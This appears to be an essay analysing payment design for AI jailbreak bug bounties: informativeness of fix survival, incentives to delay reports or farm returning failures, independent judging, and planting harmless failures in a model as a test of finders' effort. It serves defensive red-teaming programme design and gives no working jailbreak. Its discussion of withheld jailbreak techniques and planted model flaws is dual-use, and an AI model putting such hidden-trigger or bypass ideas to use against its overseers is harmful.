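*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) gives the example of a machine repairman whose effort determines how long the machine is likely to run, so it makes sense to pay him partly by running time. In a bounty programme, however, the finder only reports the failure, and the developer repairs it.

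An insurance example from the lecture is a closer comparison. A householder's precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes. Under the best policy, the householder pays a fixed amount after any break-in and the insurer covers the rest. Making the householder pay more after a larger loss would add risk without rewarding better precautions.

A finder may have some influence on how long a fix lasts, but the fix's survival will usually add little to what the developer already knows about how thorough the report was. Suppose a fix lasts a year 60% of the time after a thorough report and 45% of the time after a shallow one. Survival is then 1.33 times as likely after a thorough report. If thorough reports pass the secret tasks 80% of the time and shallow ones 20%, a pass is four times as likely for a thorough report, and the developer has the result within days.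 Survival is still informative if it helps to separate thorough from shallow reports with the same test result.

A noisy measure should also carry less money. In Holmström's simplest model with pay proportional to results, the best share of measured output to give the worker is

*α* = 1/(1 + *rσ*²*k*),

where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *σ*² is the variance of the noise in the measure, and *k* is how quickly further effort becomes more costly. If *rσ*²*k* equals 1, the share is one half. If the variance is four times as large, the share falls to one fifth.

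Holmström's discussion of relative performance suggests a fairer version of the holdback, in which the developer would withhold payment only when a fix fails while most others of the same age survive. If a release undoes most recent fixes, the training is probably the cause, whereas if it undoes only one, that report or repair may have been shallow. But this comparison requires many similar fixes, and only the developer would have the records.

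Holmström's basic model also differs from this case in a way that favours the original argument. In the model, the result depends on the worker's effort and on chance, but here the developer can change how long a fix lasts and pays less when the fix fails. Secret tasks chosen in advance and written predictions reward depth more directly, without giving the developer the same power over the result.

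### When a finder gains by waiting

Prompt payment doesn't guarantee prompt reports. Suppose a finder can earn $25,000 now but expects the reward to rise to $50,000 later. There is an 80% chance that the failure survives retraining until then and a 70% chance that nobody else reports it first. If the two chances are independent, waiting is worth

0.8 × 0.7 × $50,000 = $28,000.

The finder gains $3,000 on average by keeping quiet, while the failure stays open.

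OpenAI created a similar choice when it doubled its biology bounty in July 2026. GPT-5.5 was still in scope, so someone who had broken that model in June could have earned more by waiting. A finder who waits for a new programme may also not be admitted. Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026) notes that selection for the $50,000 bounty is not guaranteed. If the chance of admission is below 89%, the finder in the example should report now.

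A finder's dislike of risk can also cancel the gain. Holmström's model values a risky payment at its expected amount minus half of *r* times its variance, where *r* measures dislike of risk. This is a reasonable approximation here. A finder who would accept $18,750 in cash in place of an even chance of $50,000 has an *r* of 0.00002 per dollar. For this finder, the 56% chance of $50,000 is worth about $21,800, less than the $25,000 available now.

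Google ran into the waiting problem with Pwnium, an annual contest run by its Chrome security team. In *Pwnium V* (Willis, 2015), the company said that anyone who found a good enough chain of bugs would very likely save it for the contest. Meanwhile, users remained at risk, and the finder might lose the prize to someone else who reported the same bug. Google therefore replaced the contest with a year-round reward of up to $50,000.

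AI developers recreate this problem when they run bounties in short rounds. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI's security programme will run short campaigns that pay extra for findings in newly launched features. Finders can't attack a feature before it exists, but they could save a general technique for the next campaign.

The rules on back payment and duplicate reports change the finder's choice considerably:

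| Rule | Value of reporting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first reporter earns the reward | $25,000 | $28,000 |
| A later reporter shares it equally with the first | $25,000 | $34,000 |
| Every reporter earns it in full | $25,000 | $40,000 |
| Only the first reporter earns it, with full back payment after an increase | $50,000 | $28,000 |

The second and third rows assume that a finder who waited can still prove the discovery after someone else has reported it.

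Back payment works only if finders expect it when they decide whether to report. OpenAI's November increase covered bounties from the previous 30 days and reports still awaiting a decision. Suppose finders expected the same treatment next time and thought the increase equally likely on any day of the coming year. Reporting now would be better than waiting if the increase had more than a 12% chance ($3,000/$25,000) of falling within the protected period, which would have to last about 44 days. Thirty days alone would be slightly too short, but a two-week wait for a decision would make up the difference. A standing promise of six months' protection would give finders much less reason to wait.

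The rule that only the first reporter earns the reward also discourages waiting, especially in a programme with many participants. If the chance that nobody else reports the failure falls below 62.5%, the finder in the example does better to report now. But the rule has drawbacks. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that a single prize gives the best chance of finding something, but isn't always the best choice for the organisation once it takes the payment into account. Inviting more people can even lower the chance of success, because each expects to win less often. In the model, the winner is drawn at random from everyone who succeeds, so the results don't cover a race to report first.

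### Farming returned failures

Renewing a payment each time a failure returns gives finders a reason to prefer weak repairs. A finder could report one narrow prompt, keep the general technique private, and use it to reproduce the failure after each release.

Suppose a full report leads to a fix that has a 20% chance of failing at each of three releases a year, and the developer repairs it every time. If the finder earns $12,500 each time the failure returns, the expected payment is $7,500. A deliberately narrow report that raises the chance to 50% increases the expected payment to $18,750, a gain of $11,250. But the narrow report would fail the secret tasks and earn no bonus for the cause, so the finder would give up the $11,000 that revealing the full technique would have earned. Farming therefore pays $250 more than full disclosure.

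If the developer pays for at most one return a year, the gain from a narrow report falls to about $4,800 and the full report is clearly better. The developer can reduce the gain further by rerunning stored prompts before each release, which leaves finders only the failures those prompts miss. If a supposed return also works on the old repaired version, it is a bypass of a partial fix and should be paid under the ordinary bounty.

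Letting anyone claim a renewed payment would keep the original finder from relying on it, but could also attract people who use AI to replay old prompts in bulk. Renewed payments therefore fit better in a private programme, where the developer knows the participants and can exclude anyone who does this. A loyalty scheme such as OpenAI's, which has five tiers with bonuses that increase at higher tiers, gives regular finders more to lose if they are excluded.

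### Who decides whether a condition is met

An independent judge reduces the developer's temptation to rule harshly. Suppose a finder has an 80% chance of passing the secret tasks, but thinks there is a 25% chance that the developer will then wrongly deny the $10,000. That risk lowers the value of the holdback to the finder by $2,000. A judge who cuts the chance of a wrong denial to 5% restores $1,600 of that value, so a $500 review would be worthwhile even if every report needed one. Reviewing only disputed decisions would cost less.

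The judge needs a saved copy of the unrepaired model, the secret tasks, the permitted number of tries and the scoring rules. The developer should settle these before the finder submits the report. A panel of AI models could judge routine cases, as in Franco's study, and a person could hear appeals, as in the 2025 agent challenge. A government institute would be a sensible judge for biology jailbreaks that few people should see.

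A judge can't easily be independent if the developer chooses them and may hire them again. Paying the judge a flat fee for each case, whatever the decision, removes the most direct conflict of interest. Paying that fee from a fund supported by several developers would make the judge less dependent on any one of them.

### Planted flaws as a test of effort

A developer can learn more about a finder's effort by planting a flaw and seeing who finds it. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024) propose this for software in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, mainly to encourage people to search. Real flaws may not exist, so a finder might expect too little from looking for them, but a planted flaw adds another chance of a reward. In their model, one planted flaw gives the full benefit. Planting one helps most when real flaws are valuable or likely to exist, or when the budget is small.

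The main example has two potential finders, with search costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. A real flaw exists with probability one half, and if it does, each person who searches has a one-half chance of finding it. Finding it is worth 2 to the organisation, which can promise at most 0.5 in rewards.

| | Without a planted flaw | With a planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Highest search cost at which a finder takes part | 0.12 | 0.22 |
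| Chance that someone finds an existing real flaw | 12% | 21% |
| Organisation's expected gain after rewards | 0.088 | 0.111 |

The organisation gains 26% more, even though it now pays for a flaw it already knew about. With a budget above about 0.94, planting a flaw wouldn't help, because the reward for real flaws could attract enough searching on its own. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* adds that once the organisation counts the cost of the rewards, it can be best to plant a flaw only some of the time.

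Planted flaws also fit the informativeness principle well. Finding one is evidence of a search, and the result doesn't depend on whether the developer's last repair worked. A bonus for finding one could solve the problem with flat retest fees. Suppose a careful eight-hour retest costs the finder $800 and has a 90% chance of revealing the planted flaw, while a careless half-hour retest costs $50 and has a 10% chance. With a flat fee of $200 and a $1,000 bonus for finding the planted flaw, a careful finder expects to gain $300 and a careless one $250. The developer pays $1,100 on average for a careful retest.

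Gersbach and colleagues suggest two further uses for planted flaws. Developers could first read reports from people who had found the planted flaw, which would help when most submissions are invalid. Developers could also use planted flaws to estimate how many people are searching and how far they have got.

Finders need to know that the planted flaw exists. A notary could confirm it, or the developer could publish a cryptographic commitment, a record that hides the flaw during the search and that the developer can't alter afterwards. A commitment could also prove that the developer chose its secret tasks before a report arrived.

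Planting a failure in a model is harder than adding a faulty line of code. The *AuditBench* experiments show that it can be done, but further training could also change the model's other weaknesses. The developer should use a private test copy and a harmless target, such as a phrase that the model must never write, and change the target each time because finders may share it. Finding the planted failure is only partial evidence of a good search, since a real jailbreak may require different skills.

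### A payment schedule for a $50,000 reward

These designs can work together. The schedule below uses the invented chances from earlier. Its last column reduces the value of money by 1% for each month of waiting and assumes the same dislike of risk as in the waiting example.

| Time after verification | Condition | Amount | Chance | Expected payment | Value to the finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
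| Immediately | Developer has reproduced the jailbreak | $35,000 | 100% | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| One month | Technique works on secret tasks | $10,000 | 80% | $8,000 | $7,760 |
| Two months | Predictions about the cause hold | $5,000 | 60% | $3,000 | $2,880 |
| Total | | $50,000 | | $46,000 | $45,640 |

For the $10,000 payment, the variance is $10,000² × 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 million. Multiplying the variance by half of 0.00002 gives a risk charge of $160, which lowers the value of the expected $8,000 to $7,840. A month's delay lowers it further, to about $7,760.

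The same method gives the cost of other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Expected payment | Value to the finder | Share lost to delay and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 on verification | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% |
| The schedule above | $46,000 | $45,640 | 1% |
| $30,000 on verification, $20,000 if the fix lasts a year | $40,240 | $38,190 | 5% |
| $50,000 only if the fix lasts a year | $25,600 | $17,160 | 33% |

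Delay and risk are therefore strong objections to holding back the whole reward, but weak objections to holding back $20,000. The stronger objections to the smaller holdback are that the developer judges its own fix and that the finder has a reason to hide bypasses. If the finder also fears a 25% chance of a wrongful denial, the arrangement with the smaller holdback is worth about $36,000 to them, so even an honest developer would have to offer more to attract the same finder.

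The developer would pay for later work separately. Three careful retests a year would cost $3,300 on average. If the developer does no testing of its own, it would have a 49% chance of owing one renewed payment of $12,500 during the year, which would add about $6,100 and bring the total expected cost to $55,400. A developer with only $50,000 to spend on average could cut the first payment to $29,600, or catch more of the returned failures before release.
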